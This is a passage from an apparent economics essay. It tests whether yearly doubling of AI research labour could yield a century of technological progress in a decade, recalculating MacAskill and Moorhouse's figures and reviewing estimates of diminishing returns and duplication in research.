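| 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.0% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 81 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.4% | 14.3% | 21.3% | 102 |

The historical record is therefore compatible with either half a century or a full century of progress in ten years. The difference matters more for AI than for human researchers, because when a research force grows by 4 percent a year for generations, the steady state describes most of what happens, whereas a yearly doubling may not last much longer than the transition to that state.

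*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds that, in a model of this kind, innovation can move in cycles and never converge when existing knowledge makes new ideas much harder to find. The equation used here cannot produce such cycles if research labour grows at a constant rate, because a logistic curve approaches its limit without overshooting.

### When the doubling stops

Growth in technology slows once research labour stops growing, and it would slow quickly after a run of yearly doublings. Suppose research labour doubles every year for ten years and then stays at 1,024 times its original level. Only the drag then affects the growth rate, which falls from 19.9 percent to 13.5 percent within a year, 5.9 percent after five years and 3.4 percent after ten.

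Technology would still roughly double over that second decade. But growth would soon fall to a few percent a year, even with a research force a thousand times as large as today's. Growth of around 20 percent a year lasts only as long as companies can keep doubling the supply of AI researchers every year.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much research effort would have to grow to produce a century of technological progress in ten years. They define a century of progress as what a hundred years would bring if the number of researchers kept growing at its past average rate. With technology improving by 1.25 percent a year, it would become about 3.5 times as advanced over that century. To illustrate, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade, which puts the first Moon landing in the middle of 1929.

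They conclude that total research effort would have to rise 600-fold or more, at roughly one doubling a year. Their derivation starts from the steady state. If technology is to advance ten times as fast, the number of researchers must grow ten times as fast, by 40 percent a year instead of 4. But growth would take years to reach its new rate, so they front-load the research. They imagine that research effort jumps on the first day by just enough to make technology advance ten times as fast at once. With λ at 0.75, the jump has to be 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5-fold. After that, growth of 40 percent a year is enough to keep the pace up. Over ten years it multiplies research effort by 1.4^10, or about 29, and 21.5 times 29 is roughly 620. (The formula printed in their footnote has the growth rate of technology where the 40 percent should be, but the arithmetic uses the right number.)

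A 620-fold rise over ten years averages 90 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate numerically that without the initial jump, research effort would have to grow somewhat faster, at around 100 percent a year. Later in the paper they put the required increase at roughly 1,000-fold.

The 620-fold figure is too low because the model's steady-state formula uses continuously compounded rates. Continuous growth of 40 percent a year multiplies research effort by 55 in ten years, not 29. The front-loaded path then requires a rise of about 1,180-fold, or 103 percent a year on average. With this correction, the derivation agrees with the paper's numerical answer.

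The next table shows the result recalculated for several paths, using Jones's solution with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. The second column gives research labour at the end of the decade as a multiple of human research labour at the start.

| Path over ten years | Final research labour | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 21.5-fold jump, then 1.4-fold growth each year | 620 | 89 |
| 21.5-fold jump, then 40 percent compounded continuously | 1,180 | 100 |
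| Total doubles yearly from the human level | 1,024 | 81 |
| Total doubles yearly from twice the human level | 2,048 | 97 |
| AI doubles yearly from parity, humans constant | 1,025 | 81 |
| Total grows 121 percent a year from the human level | 2,740 | 100 |

A yearly doubling thus yields between 81 and 97 years of progress, depending on where it starts. MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind a decade that begins soon after parity, when people and AI systems together do twice as much research as people alone. If AI research labour doubles every year from that point, the result is 81 years, because the human contribution soon becomes negligible and the total is then about the same as if it had started from the human level. Reaching 97 years requires the total to double every year, which means that AI research labour has to triple in the first year if human research labour stays constant.

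The headline figure is therefore still right as a round number after recalculation. A yearly doubling of research labour gives somewhat less than a century of innovation in a decade, and a full century takes growth of between 103 and 121 percent a year. Uncertainty about λ matters far more than any of these corrections, since it alone moves the answer between 51 and 102 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that there could be a fixed lag of a few years before more research effort affects technology. They think a lag would delay the fast decade but not prevent it.

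### Fivefold growth

The same formulas can be used to check MacAskill and Moorhouse's slower scenario, in which AI research labour grows 5-fold a year after parity. They solve the model numerically and find that technology becomes around 50 times as advanced in ten years. They base their figure of more than three centuries of progress on this result.

Jones's solution gives a lower figure. Technology rises 33-fold if total research labour starts at the human level and 41-fold if it starts at twice that level, equivalent to about 280 and 297 years of progress. The gap may come from the length of the time steps in their calculation. A simulation that uses one-year steps and applies each year's final research effort to the whole year gives a 49-fold rise. The same shortcut raises the figure for a yearly doubling from 81 years of progress to 93. It exaggerates progress because research effort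 is much lower at the start of a year than at the end, and it does so more when effort grows faster.

The correction makes little difference to their argument, which needs only one century of progress in a decade. It does show how steeply returns diminish in this model. After ten years, fivefold yearly growth leaves research labour nearly 10,000 times as large as yearly doubling does, but produces only about three times as much progress. Progress depends on the number of times research labour doubles. Ten years of fivefold growth is a ten-million-fold rise, or about 23 doublings, and a century of progress takes 10 to 12. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse can say that research effort could grow less than half as fast and still deliver a century of progress in a decade.

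### If the power law fails

All these results assume that a 1 percent rise in research labour always raises the rate of innovation by the same percentage, 0.75 percent, however many researchers there already are. In a footnote that credits the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable equation. Researchers take on the work that is easiest to divide up first, so an ever larger research force is left with work that has to be done in sequence. The rate of innovation then rises with the logarithm of research labour:

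growth of A = θ × ln(S)

Here θ is a constant, and the units of S are chosen so that a 1 percent rise in research labour initially has the same effect as before. The equation omits fishing-out, which makes it too optimistic in that respect. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from growth of 1.5 percent a year and find that a ten-million-fold rise in research labour raises it to 19.6 percent. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear, especially once fishing-out is included.

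They do not apply this equation to a yearly doubling, but doing so adds 0.78 percentage points to the growth rate each year, raising it from 1.5 percent to 9.3 percent after ten years. Over those ten years, technology advances as much as it would in about 36 years at the old pace. The growth rate takes 17 doublings to rise tenfold, even ignoring fishing-out. Past data cannot easily rule out this equation, because they cover only four doublings in 90 years, and over that range a logarithm and a power law can look much alike.

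*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a figure close to a century of progress in a decade without relying on growth rates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. The paper explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it can be made faster. If 90 percent of scientific work is routine and AI makes it almost instantaneous, the other 10 percent still takes as long as before, because it consists of insights that must come one after another. The whole job is then at most ten times as fast, which matches only the slow end of Amodei's range. Five years would require the sequential part to be no more than 5 percent.

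Both arguments imply a century's worth of progress in about ten years, but they differ on the effect of adding more researchers. In the growth model, technology is advancing 16 times as fast as before by the tenth year of doubling, and the rate would be higher if research labour grew faster than that. Under Amdahl's law, progress can never be more than ten times as fast as it was, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how quickly their number grows.

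## How much harder ideas become to find as knowledge grows

The growth rate that technology eventually reaches when research labour doubles every year depends heavily on the fishing-out parameter β. MacAskill and Moorhouse took their value of 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues, whose data also yield 0.2 for computer chips, more than 6 for corn, and about 3 for the whole economy if researchers never duplicate each other's work. With this doubling, technology would eventually grow more than 300 percent a year if all of it behaved like chips, and about 11 percent a year if all of it behaved like corn.

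### From research spending to β

Economists estimate β by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of people working to improve it, and tracking how fast this ratio, called research productivity, falls as the technology advances. For example, if λ is 1 and raising crop yields by 2 percent a year takes 1,000 researchers at first but 4,000 once yields have doubled, β is 2.

The hard part is counting the researchers. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers to get what they call the effective number of researchers. *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence* (Clancy, 2023) gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000, all adjusted for inflation. The effective number is 1,000 in both years, whereas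 adjusting for consumer prices alone would suggest that research had quadrupled. The effective number is not a headcount, because the spending also pays for equipment and materials.

For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues compare TFP growth in each decade since the 1930s with national spending on research and other intellectual property. Research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year on average, while TFP grew by about 1.65 percent a year. If λ is 1, β is 5.1 divided by 1.65, or about 3.1. Each time the technology level doubles, a further percentage point of growth takes 8.6 times as much research labour.

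Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Actual effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, doubling every 16 years, so growth slowed. Because of this slowdown, the calculations for a yearly doubling started from growth of 1.25 percent rather than 1.65. In the model, growth would settle at roughly 1.25 percent if research labour kept growing by 4 percent a year. The "naive" method of dividing 1.65 by 4.3 leaves out the slowdown and would give growth of about 27 percent under a yearly doubling, instead of 22.

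If λ is 0.75, duplication explains part of the fall. Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, which should have raised the growth rate of technology by only 3.2 percent a year. The growth rate instead fell by about 0.8 percent a year, so fishing-out must have lowered it by 4.0 percent a year. Dividing 4.0 by 1.65 gives the 2.4 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use.

The estimate of β also depends on the choice of wage. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented. The pay of a researcher of constant ability would then have risen faster than the average graduate's, and the number of effective researchers would have grown more slowly than it seems. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in their *Online Appendix*, allow for this by adding 1 percentage point a year to wage growth, which lowers the economy's β from 3.1 to 2.5. Using GDP per person in place of the wage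 gives 2.6. The correction for talent deserves some weight for AI because copies of a model are all equally able, so a β that partly reflects weaker recruits would be too high for a research force made of copies.

### Chips, crops and medicines

The next table gives results from the appendix for a range of technologies, using the adjusted wage and λ = 1. The last column, calculated here from β, shows how much more research a given percentage gain takes once the technology has doubled.

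| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Research needed after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | 4.1% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 5.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Semiconductor industry (TFP) | 1975–2011 | 4.6% | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Agriculture (TFP), US research | 1970–2007 | 2.7% | 1.6 | 3.0 times |
| Agriculture (TFP), global research | 1980–2010 | 4.5% | 2.7 | 6.5 times |
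| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 8.9% | 6.4 | 84 times |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.2% | 3.8 | 14 times |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | 10.1% | 1.0 | 2.0 times |

Chips have the lowest β in the table even though their research productivity fell faster each year than the economy's. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. Jones notes that if β had been zero, the growth rate of chip density would also have risen 18-fold, from 35 percent a year to more than 600. But the 18-fold increase in effort was spread over about 20 doublings, so each one made the next only about 15 percent harder. TFP takes about 40 years to double at 1.65 percent a year, so a similar yearly decline in research productivity amounts to a much larger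 decline per doubling.

β is hard to compare across fields because it depends on the unit of progress. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its transistor count, then β is 0.4 for usefulness and 0.2 for transistor count. Doubling chip density also affects the economy much less than doubling TFP. The chip figure shows that one technology can improve rapidly for decades, but it is not evidence that the whole economy could do the same with more researchers.

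The estimates of β for corn and cotton depend heavily on which research is counted. Spending on better corn seeds grew much faster than spending on seeds and crop protection together, so the same harvests give a β of 6.4 when only seed research is counted and 3.8 when crop protection is included. For cotton, β is 1.8 with seed research alone and −1.7 with the wider measure. The negative value would mean that cotton yields became easier to improve, and it is the only case in the appendix's tables where research productivity rose.

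New drugs, like ideas in the other fields, seem to have become harder to find, but the data give no usable β. The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year has shown little trend since 1970, while the drug industry's research effort has risen about ninefold. Approvals per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold fall by 2014. Bloom and colleagues do not fit an exponent because they count drugs per year rather than percentage improvements. Their count treats a minor drug and a breakthrough alike. They also compared the years of life that medicine saves with the number of scientific articles and clinical trials, and Clancy reports that on this measure too, the same amount of research saved fewer years of life over time.

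### What a yearly doubling implies at each β

Suppose λ is 1 and research labour doubles every year, starting when technology is growing by 1.25 percent a year. The table shows how technology would then develop if each of these values of β applied to the whole economy. The figures are new calculations using the formulas in the last section.

| β | Where the value comes from | Growth of A after 5 years | After 10 years | Steady state | A after 10 years (start = 1) |
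|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Romer's equation | 40% | 1,280% | none | 100 million |
| 0.2 | Transistors per chip | 36% | 273% | 347% | 2,270 |
| 1.0 | Sales of listed firms | 26% | 66% | 69% | 19 |
| 1.6 | Agriculture, US research | 21% | 42% | 43% | 8.5 |
| 2.5 | Economy, adjusted wage | 17% | 27% | 28% | 4.7 |
| 3.1 | Economy, original wage | 15% | 22% | 22% | 3.7 |
| 6.4 | Corn yields, seed research only | 8.7% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 2.1 |

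The hundred-million-fold gain under Romer's equation is better read as a reason to doubt the equation than as a forecast. Any positive β puts a ceiling on growth, but when β is 0.2 the ceiling is so high that growth has not reached it after ten years.

The two values for the whole economy are much closer together. They imply steady-state growth of between 22 and 28 percent, and both give at least a century's worth of progress in the decade. The dispute over the wage measure therefore matters less to the result than the dispute over whether Bloom and colleagues interpret the economy's β correctly.

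β hardly matters for the first few years, because technology has not yet advanced far enough for the drag to build up. After two years of doubling, the growth rate is between 3.7 and 5.0 percent for every β in the table. An observer could not tell from early TFP whether growth would level off at 11 percent or reach hundreds of percent.

### Why estimates for AI software are so uncertain

Software should be a good place to measure β, since its efficiency can be defined exactly by how much computing a program needs to reach a given standard. Erdil and colleagues examine the open-source chess engine Stockfish, whose developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024. Each version can be compared with earlier ones to see how much less computing it needs to play equally well, which gives a cleaner record of output than most technologies have.

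Even the computer chess data are hard to interpret, because efficiency drifted upwards with small fluctuations and then jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks into the engine. An estimate from the years before the jump can differ a good deal from one for the whole period, even if the difficulty of chess programming did not change. The simplest statistical models also don't allow for jumps. Erdil and colleagues therefore set out methods for different kinds of data, beginning with the naive ratio and a linear regression. They fit a model of random progress with drift, fluctuations and sudden jumps when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, they combine such a model with prior beliefs about plausible values, so the answer partly reflects those beliefs.

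Better statistics cannot settle whose work to count, however, and for AI software that choice can greatly change the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of AI training. Suppose, for illustration, that staff at the leading laboratories doubled each year while the number of machine-learning researchers worldwide grew by 20 percent a year. With λ at 1, and progress and inputs both growing steadily, counting only the laboratory staff gives a β of 0.63, while counting all machine-learning researchers gives 0.17. If research labour then doubled every year, software efficiency would keep improving threefold a year under the first estimate but would improve 65-fold a year under the second.

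Both estimates also leave out the computing power that laboratories use for experiments, which Erdil and colleagues cite as one example of a missing input. If growth in experiments caused part of the threefold gain, researchers caused less of it, and doubling the researchers alone would do less than either figure suggests.

### Constant gains and falling percentages

Some critics accept the data of Bloom and colleagues but dispute that research productivity is falling. Clancy illustrates the disagreement with US corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields went from about 100 to about 150 bushels per acre, annual growth fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues would call this a decline in research productivity. A critic can reply that each year of research added as many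 bushels per acre at the end as at the beginning.

In the idea production function, both descriptions correspond to a β of 1. The corn example is unusually informative because research was constant, which removes λ from the calculation. It gives a much lower β than the 3.8 or 6.4 in the table because it covers all agricultural research, while Bloom and colleagues count corn research, which grew. If β were 1 for the whole economy and λ were also 1, a yearly doubling would produce growth of 69 percent a year, three times the usual result.

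According to Jones, even absolute gains have become harder to achieve in the economy as a whole. With λ set to 1, the aggregate data imply a β near 3. If β were 1, each researcher would have kept adding the same absolute amount to TFP, and TFP would by now be growing about as fast as the research force, at more than 4 percent a year.

That answer depends on λ. A β of 1 fits the long-run record equally well if λ is only about 0.2, meaning that most of the work of additional researchers is wasted. If research labour doubles every year, growth then rises slowly to about 14 percent a year. After ten years, technology is growing by 3.9 percent a year and has advanced as far as it would have in about 19 years at the old pace. So even if a critic is right about constant absolute gains, the resulting forecast may be less dramatic than the one implied by Bloom and colleagues' numbers.

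The economist Thomas Philippon makes a stronger claim in *Additive Growth* (2022), that measured TFP tends to grow by constant amounts, not constant percentages. Research effort rose throughout the postwar decades, so if the additions to TFP were steady, each researcher cannot have kept contributing the same amount. Either fishing-out and duplication happened to offset the extra effort, which the usual model can accommodate, or the additions do not depend on research effort at all. In the second case, doubling research labour every year would not speed up growth, and technology would gain its usual 12 or 13 percent over the decade.

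### Rising returns in company data

Two studies of US firms dispute the finding itself. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) uses confidential Census Bureau records on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. It finds that the effect of a firm's R&D on its output rose sharply, as did the return on an additional dollar of R&D. Productivity growth nevertheless stagnated. The paper attributes this to rivals' R&D also becoming more effective, which makes innovations obsolete sooner, so a firm's stock of useful research builds up more slowly.

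The other, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, is the work by Fort, Goldschlag and their coauthors that EIG described. They count firms' patents as ideas and find that the percentage increase in patents from 1 percent more R&D stayed flat or rose.

These results are hard to reconcile with every laboratory finding fewer ideas than its predecessors did, but easier to reconcile with a high β for the economy. Comparing firms shows how much a company gains by doing more research than others, but does not easily detect a decline that affects all firms at once. Fishing-out from a shared stock of knowledge would cause such a decline, even among firms that do no research, because they rely partly on ideas from elsewhere. The number of patents can also grow while each one contributes less. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock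 of ideas, which suggests a β nearer to zero than to 3, but studies in this literature often count patents as the output.

The effect of obsolescence on a yearly doubling depends on whether society loses as much as the firm does. When a rival's better machine replaces a company's product, the company loses its whole investment, while buyers gain the difference between the two machines. If the improvements are real, rising returns to R&D would mean that AI researchers were joining an activity that had become more productive. If firms increasingly spend on research to take customers from each other, much of the additional research would cancel out. In the extreme case where obsolescence rises in proportion to everybody's research, a firm that doubles its research along with its rivals gains nothing. This loss comes from many people working at the same time, not from the level of technology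 already reached, so it would lower λ without changing β.

### More products and new technologies

Economists including Alwyn Young developed a different defence of Romer's equation in the 1990s. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of product, and each needs its own researchers. The total number of researchers can then rise while the number working on each product stays the same. If growth depends on research per product, growth then stays constant, and ideas need not be getting harder to find.

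Bloom and colleagues studied particular technologies as well as national data, partly to test whether research productivity had fallen because research was spread across more products. If that were the whole explanation, productivity within a single line of research should have held up, but it fell for transistors, corn, soybeans and wheat. A widening range of products may still explain some of the aggregate decline.

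The effect of a yearly doubling would depend on what the new researchers did. If the number of products kept growing by 4 percent a year while research labour doubled, research on each product would nearly double every year. The growth rate would rise from 1.25 percent to about 860 percent in ten years, close to Romer's path. If AI researchers instead created new products as fast as their own number grew, research per product would not change and neither would the growth rate. The model treats a product as a line of research that needs its own staff. Historical data cannot show whether AI researchers would start new lines or join existing ones.

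Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel object to the focus on single technologies. Clancy summarises their point with the example of people inventing the automobile instead of continuing to breed faster horses. Each technology may run into diminishing returns while researchers move on to new ones, so a study of corn or transistors would miss the most important kind of progress. Even within computing, some engineers consider transistor density too narrow a measure, because designers also improve chips in other ways, such as energy efficiency.

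Broader measures partly address this. Years of life saved include gains from successive kinds of treatment, from antibiotics to gene therapy, and a company's sales include gains from any technology it sells. Research productivity declines on both measures. Clancy reports that studies of firms in China and Germany found the same pattern, and that a study covering 1996 to 2015 found it in most of the countries and industries it examined. TFP is broader still, but factors other than ideas also affect it, such as the shift of spending towards services and the falling mobility of American workers. Removing any slowdown they cause would lower the estimated β and raise the growth that a yearly doubling of research labour produces. Clancy finds considerable agreement that constant percentage growth has required more and more research, but much less agreement about why.

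### Applying β to a much faster expansion

Those reasons matter because the model takes a β measured while research effort grew by about 4 percent a year and applies it to research labour that grows by 100 percent a year. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, ten years of doubling would raise TFP 2.8-fold, which is less than the roughly fourfold rise over the 85 years behind the aggregate estimate. The speed of that rise has no precedent, though, and several effects that would be important in a fast expansion can go unnoticed when growth is slow.

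Research takes time to raise productivity. For the semiconductor industry, the appendix compares productivity growth with research effort five years earlier. Choosing a somewhat different lag hardly changes the estimated β, because research effort growing at 4.3 percent a year is only about 24 percent larger after five years. When research labour doubles every year, it is 32 times as large after five years, and the same lag would delay the acceleration in growth by half a decade.

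Chips also face a physical limit. If transistor density starts out growing by 35 percent a year and β is 0.2, the formula implies that a chip would hold about 12 billion times as many transistors after ten years of research labour doubling annually. Neighbouring transistors are already only tens of nanometres apart, and neighbouring silicon atoms are about a quarter of a nanometre apart. Even if each transistor were the size of one atom, a flat chip could hold only tens of thousands of times as many as now. Long before the predicted gain was reached, β would have to rise or engineers would have to find another way to improve computers. The record from 1971 to 2014 doesn't show which would happen first.

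The easiest assumption to miss is that research productivity falls because knowledge accumulates. Clancy lists other possible causes that depend on institutions and the passage of time, including an ageing scientific workforce, companies' retreat from basic science and the growing weight of citations in scientists' careers. These are almost impossible to separate from the effect of accumulated knowledge in the historical data, because technology improved as time passed. Comparing fields does not settle the question either. Transistor density grew about 20 times as fast as TFP, yet research productivity in chips fell only about 1.4 times as fast per year as in the whole economy. That could mean that chips have a very low β, but roughly the same pattern would appear if research everywhere were becoming less productive each year for reasons unrelated to how much had been discovered.

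If research labour doubles every year, the two explanations imply very different growth rates. If research productivity falls by 5.1 percent each calendar year regardless of what researchers discover, the decline offsets only a small part of the increase in research labour. With λ at 1, growth would pass 700 percent a year by the tenth year and keep rising, much as in Romer's model. If half the historical decline came from time and half from accumulated knowledge, growth would level off at about 43 percent, twice the usual figure. The two explanations would give similar growth rates at first. After two years of doubling, growth would be 4.3 percent if the entire decline came from knowledge and 4.5 percent if it all came from time, but after five years the figures would be 15 and 31 percent.

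## What is lost when many researchers work at once

Adding researchers can make each one less productive, even before they discover anything new, because they get in each other's way. The duplication parameter λ sets the size of this loss. With λ at 0.75, a hundredfold increase in researchers makes technology advance about 32 times as fast (100^0.75) rather than 100 times, so about two thirds of the enlarged research force's work is wasted.

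Each new researcher adds less than the last. At any size of research force, one more researcher adds λ times the average contribution, and that average falls as the force grows. After a hundredfold increase, the average contribution is 32 percent of what it was before, and one more researcher adds only 24 percent of that earlier average.

### Duplicated work and work that has to wait

Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each team picks one at random to work on for a year. On average, 10 teams will cover 9.6 different ideas, 100 teams will cover 63, and 200 teams will cover 87. Going from 10 teams to 20 raises the number of ideas covered by 90 percent, but going from 100 to 200 raises it by only 37 percent. These doublings correspond to λ values of 0.93 and 0.45. Crowding therefore lowers λ unless the number of promising ideas grows as fast as the number of teams. The idea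 production function omits this effect because it holds λ constant regardless of the number of researchers.

Other losses occur because some steps can't start until others finish. A hundred teams working at once can test a hundred catalysts sooner than one team could, but nobody can design a factory around the best one until the results are in.

Both losses depend on how many researchers there are, not on how fast each one works. If researchers and experiments were all ten times as fast, a year's progress would take about five weeks, with no more duplication than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI researchers can run much faster than human brains. A hundredfold increase in research labour made up of ten times as many researchers, each ten times as fast, would speed up innovation by a factor of 10 × 10^0.75, or 56, compared with 32 if the increase came entirely from numbers.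 The standard calculation treats all AI research labour as additional people, so it underestimates how much fast copies would speed up innovation. The underestimate is smaller where researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

### Estimates of λ

Little direct evidence supports the assumed λ of 0.75, because duplication is hard to separate from fishing-out (β) in past data. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 0.75 conservative, and cite some evidence from the economists Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5. If λ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers would make innovation ten times as fast.

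The published estimates are much lower on average. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled many earlier studies and found an average λ of around 0.2. At that value, a hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up innovation only 2.5-fold. Combined with a β of 1, this λ gave the earlier result of about 19 years of progress from ten years of yearly doubling.

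An estimate of 0.2 seems too low for the present purpose. Studies that measured research by labour, which is what S stands for, produced higher estimates. Spending is a flawed measure because, as Erdil and colleagues describe, doubling the budget of an already large field partly bids up the price of research, so it does not buy twice as much. Patent counts are flawed too, because a change in patent law can raise the number of patents without any change in research. A study that uses patents to measure research effort will then find that effort hardly matters.

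Estimates were also higher when researchers used instrumental variables to isolate changes in research effort that had an outside cause, as one would expect if poor measurement of research effort had pushed the simpler estimates towards zero. But Sequeira and Neves found lower values in samples of only rich countries, where most research takes place, and some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print some results more readily than others. A λ between 0.5 and 1 is a reasonable working range for research labour, though the average estimate in the literature is well below it.

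### Weaker recruits

Part of the apparent loss may have arisen because the additional researchers were less able than the existing ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) note in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the number of US researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the workforce about threefold. If most of the best candidates were already researchers, the expansion must have drawn in weaker ones. Each new researcher would then add less than the last, even if no two ever worked on the same problem.

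Nobody measures research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. They assume that the choice between careers was close for people who switched, so these people's pay is a guide to the ability of the marginal researcher. In the survey data they use for 2010 to 2015, people who left research had earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed, and graduates who moved into research had earned about 20 percent more than those who stayed out. Pay also became more unequal among researchers and among other graduates, as it would if both groups had taken in people of more varied ability.

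Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Nearly all of the decline comes from the growth of college education. Graduates made up about 10 percent of the workforce in 1960 and 37 percent in 2017, so researchers now come from a much wider pool.

In a July 2026 update, Ekerdt and Wu estimate the fall at 52.6 percent by 2021 and add evidence that doesn't rely on pay. Scientists and engineers in a younger generation scored lower on a standard aptitude test than those in an older one, while other workers' scores did not fall in this way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43 percent fewer citations than those who received theirs in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu concede that the later inventors may simply have been less experienced, or have had more to learn before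 they could contribute. The estimate still depends mainly on widening pay differences, which could have other causes, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

Ekerdt and Wu treat the decline in researchers' average ability as separate from λ, because ability falls when the share of the workforce in research rises, whereas duplication increases with the number of researchers. If a country's population and its research force doubled together, duplication would get worse but average ability would not change. Ekerdt and Wu set λ to 1 and ask how much of the long decline in research productivity remains after accounting for ability. In an example with TFP growth of 1.5 percent a year, they find that β drops from 1.72 to 0.93. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this work to mean that around half of the apparent loss from many people working at once is really a decline in ability.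 Their figure could come from this drop in β, but that isn't quite what Ekerdt and Wu claim.

For a yearly doubling, that drop would raise steady-state growth from 40 to 75 percent a year. The effect is smaller with the data of Bloom and colleagues because their measure of research effort grew faster, so the correction is a smaller part of that growth. A 49 percent fall over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year, close to the 1 percentage point they tried as an allowance for talent. Subtracting 1.2 points from the growth of research effort lowers their β from 3.1 to 2.4 and raises steady-state growth from 22 to 29 percent a year.

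However much weaker recruits slowed research in the past, the effect need not recur with AI, because copies of a model are all equally able. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that λ should be closer to 1 for AI researchers than for people. If weaker recruits accounted for half of the gap between 0.75 and 1, λ would be 0.875. Ten years of yearly doubling would then produce 93 years of progress, compared with 81 when λ is 0.75, if the ratio of λ to β kept its historical value. But 0.75 is an assumption, so the size of the gap has not been measured.

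### Copies that think alike

Duplication could also be worse among identical copies of one AI model. They have the same training, so they may favour the same few approaches to a problem, whereas people who trained in different places and failed at different things tend to have different hunches about what to try.

The example of 100 promising ideas shows how much this could matter. The table's second column repeats the case where teams choose independently. In the third column, every copy chooses at random from the same 20 ideas and overlooks the other 80. In the last, a coordinator gives each copy a different idea.

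| Teams or copies | Ideas covered, independent choice | Ideas covered, same 20 favourites | Ideas covered, with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 20 | 18 | 13 | 20 |
| 50 | 39 | 18 | 50 |
| 100 | 63 | 20 | 100 |
| 200 | 87 | 20 | 100 |

When AI copies favour the same ideas, λ is close to zero by the time there are 50 copies. This would be hard to notice in a small trial, because ten such copies cover almost as many ideas as ten independent teams.

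With a coordinator, λ is 1 until the ideas run out. Human researchers find it hard to coordinate, partly because patents and scientific credit go to whoever finishes first, which gives rivals a reason to keep their plans secret. Copies that work for one company have no such reason and can read each other's notes. But rivalry between companies would remain, and it cancels most of the gain. If five companies ran 20 copies each, and each company assigned its own copies to 20 different ideas chosen at random, together they would cover 67 ideas, compared with 63 for a hundred independent teams. If the five companies' models all ranked the ideas in the same order, they would cover only 20.

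MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to be expert in many fields and so better able to apply insights from one field to another. Each copy would then consider more ideas, but this helps only if different copies choose different ones. When two human teams independently reach the same result, the duplicated work has some value because each confirms the other. Agreement between AI copies is weaker confirmation, because they can share a blind spot and both be wrong.

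All the estimates of λ above come from human research, which has its own mix of secrecy, rivalry and varied training, so they are not enough to determine which column of the table AI research will resemble. λ for AI could be higher or lower than the human value.

### When each doubling adds the same amount

The logarithmic equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Philip Trammell makes growth proportional to ln(S), where S is research labour, instead of holding λ constant. Each doubling of research labour therefore adds 0.78 percentage points to the growth rate, which starts at 1.5 percent.

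The next table compares this with the power law, leaving fishing-out out of both. The last column gives the λ that would describe the effect of a small increase in research labour at that stage.

| Doublings of research labour | Growth of A, power law with λ = 0.75 | Growth of A, logarithm | Effective λ under the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 0.37 |
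| 5 | 20% | 5.4% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 272% | 9.3% | 0.12 |

The two equations give almost the same result after one doubling, but their results differ by a factor of 29 after ten. The value of λ matters about as much, since a power law gives 48 percent after ten doublings if λ is 0.5 and more than 1,500 percent if λ is 1. But once fishing-out is included, past growth ties λ to β, which narrowed the range to between 51 and 102 years of progress in a decade. Past growth does not restrict the shape of the curve in this way.

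### Why past growth cannot settle the shape

Taken literally, the logarithmic equation conflicts with the historical record. It implies zero growth when research labour was 3.8 times smaller than it is now. Research effort has grown by about 4.3 percent a year, so that was only about 30 years ago, when technology was certainly advancing.

A small change removes the conflict. If growth depends on ln(1 + S/k), where k is a constant, a small research force duplicates almost no work, and a very large one still gains a fixed amount from each doubling. If k is set so that the effective λ is 0.75 today, the effective λ would have been 0.98 in 1930, when the research force was about a twentieth of its present size.

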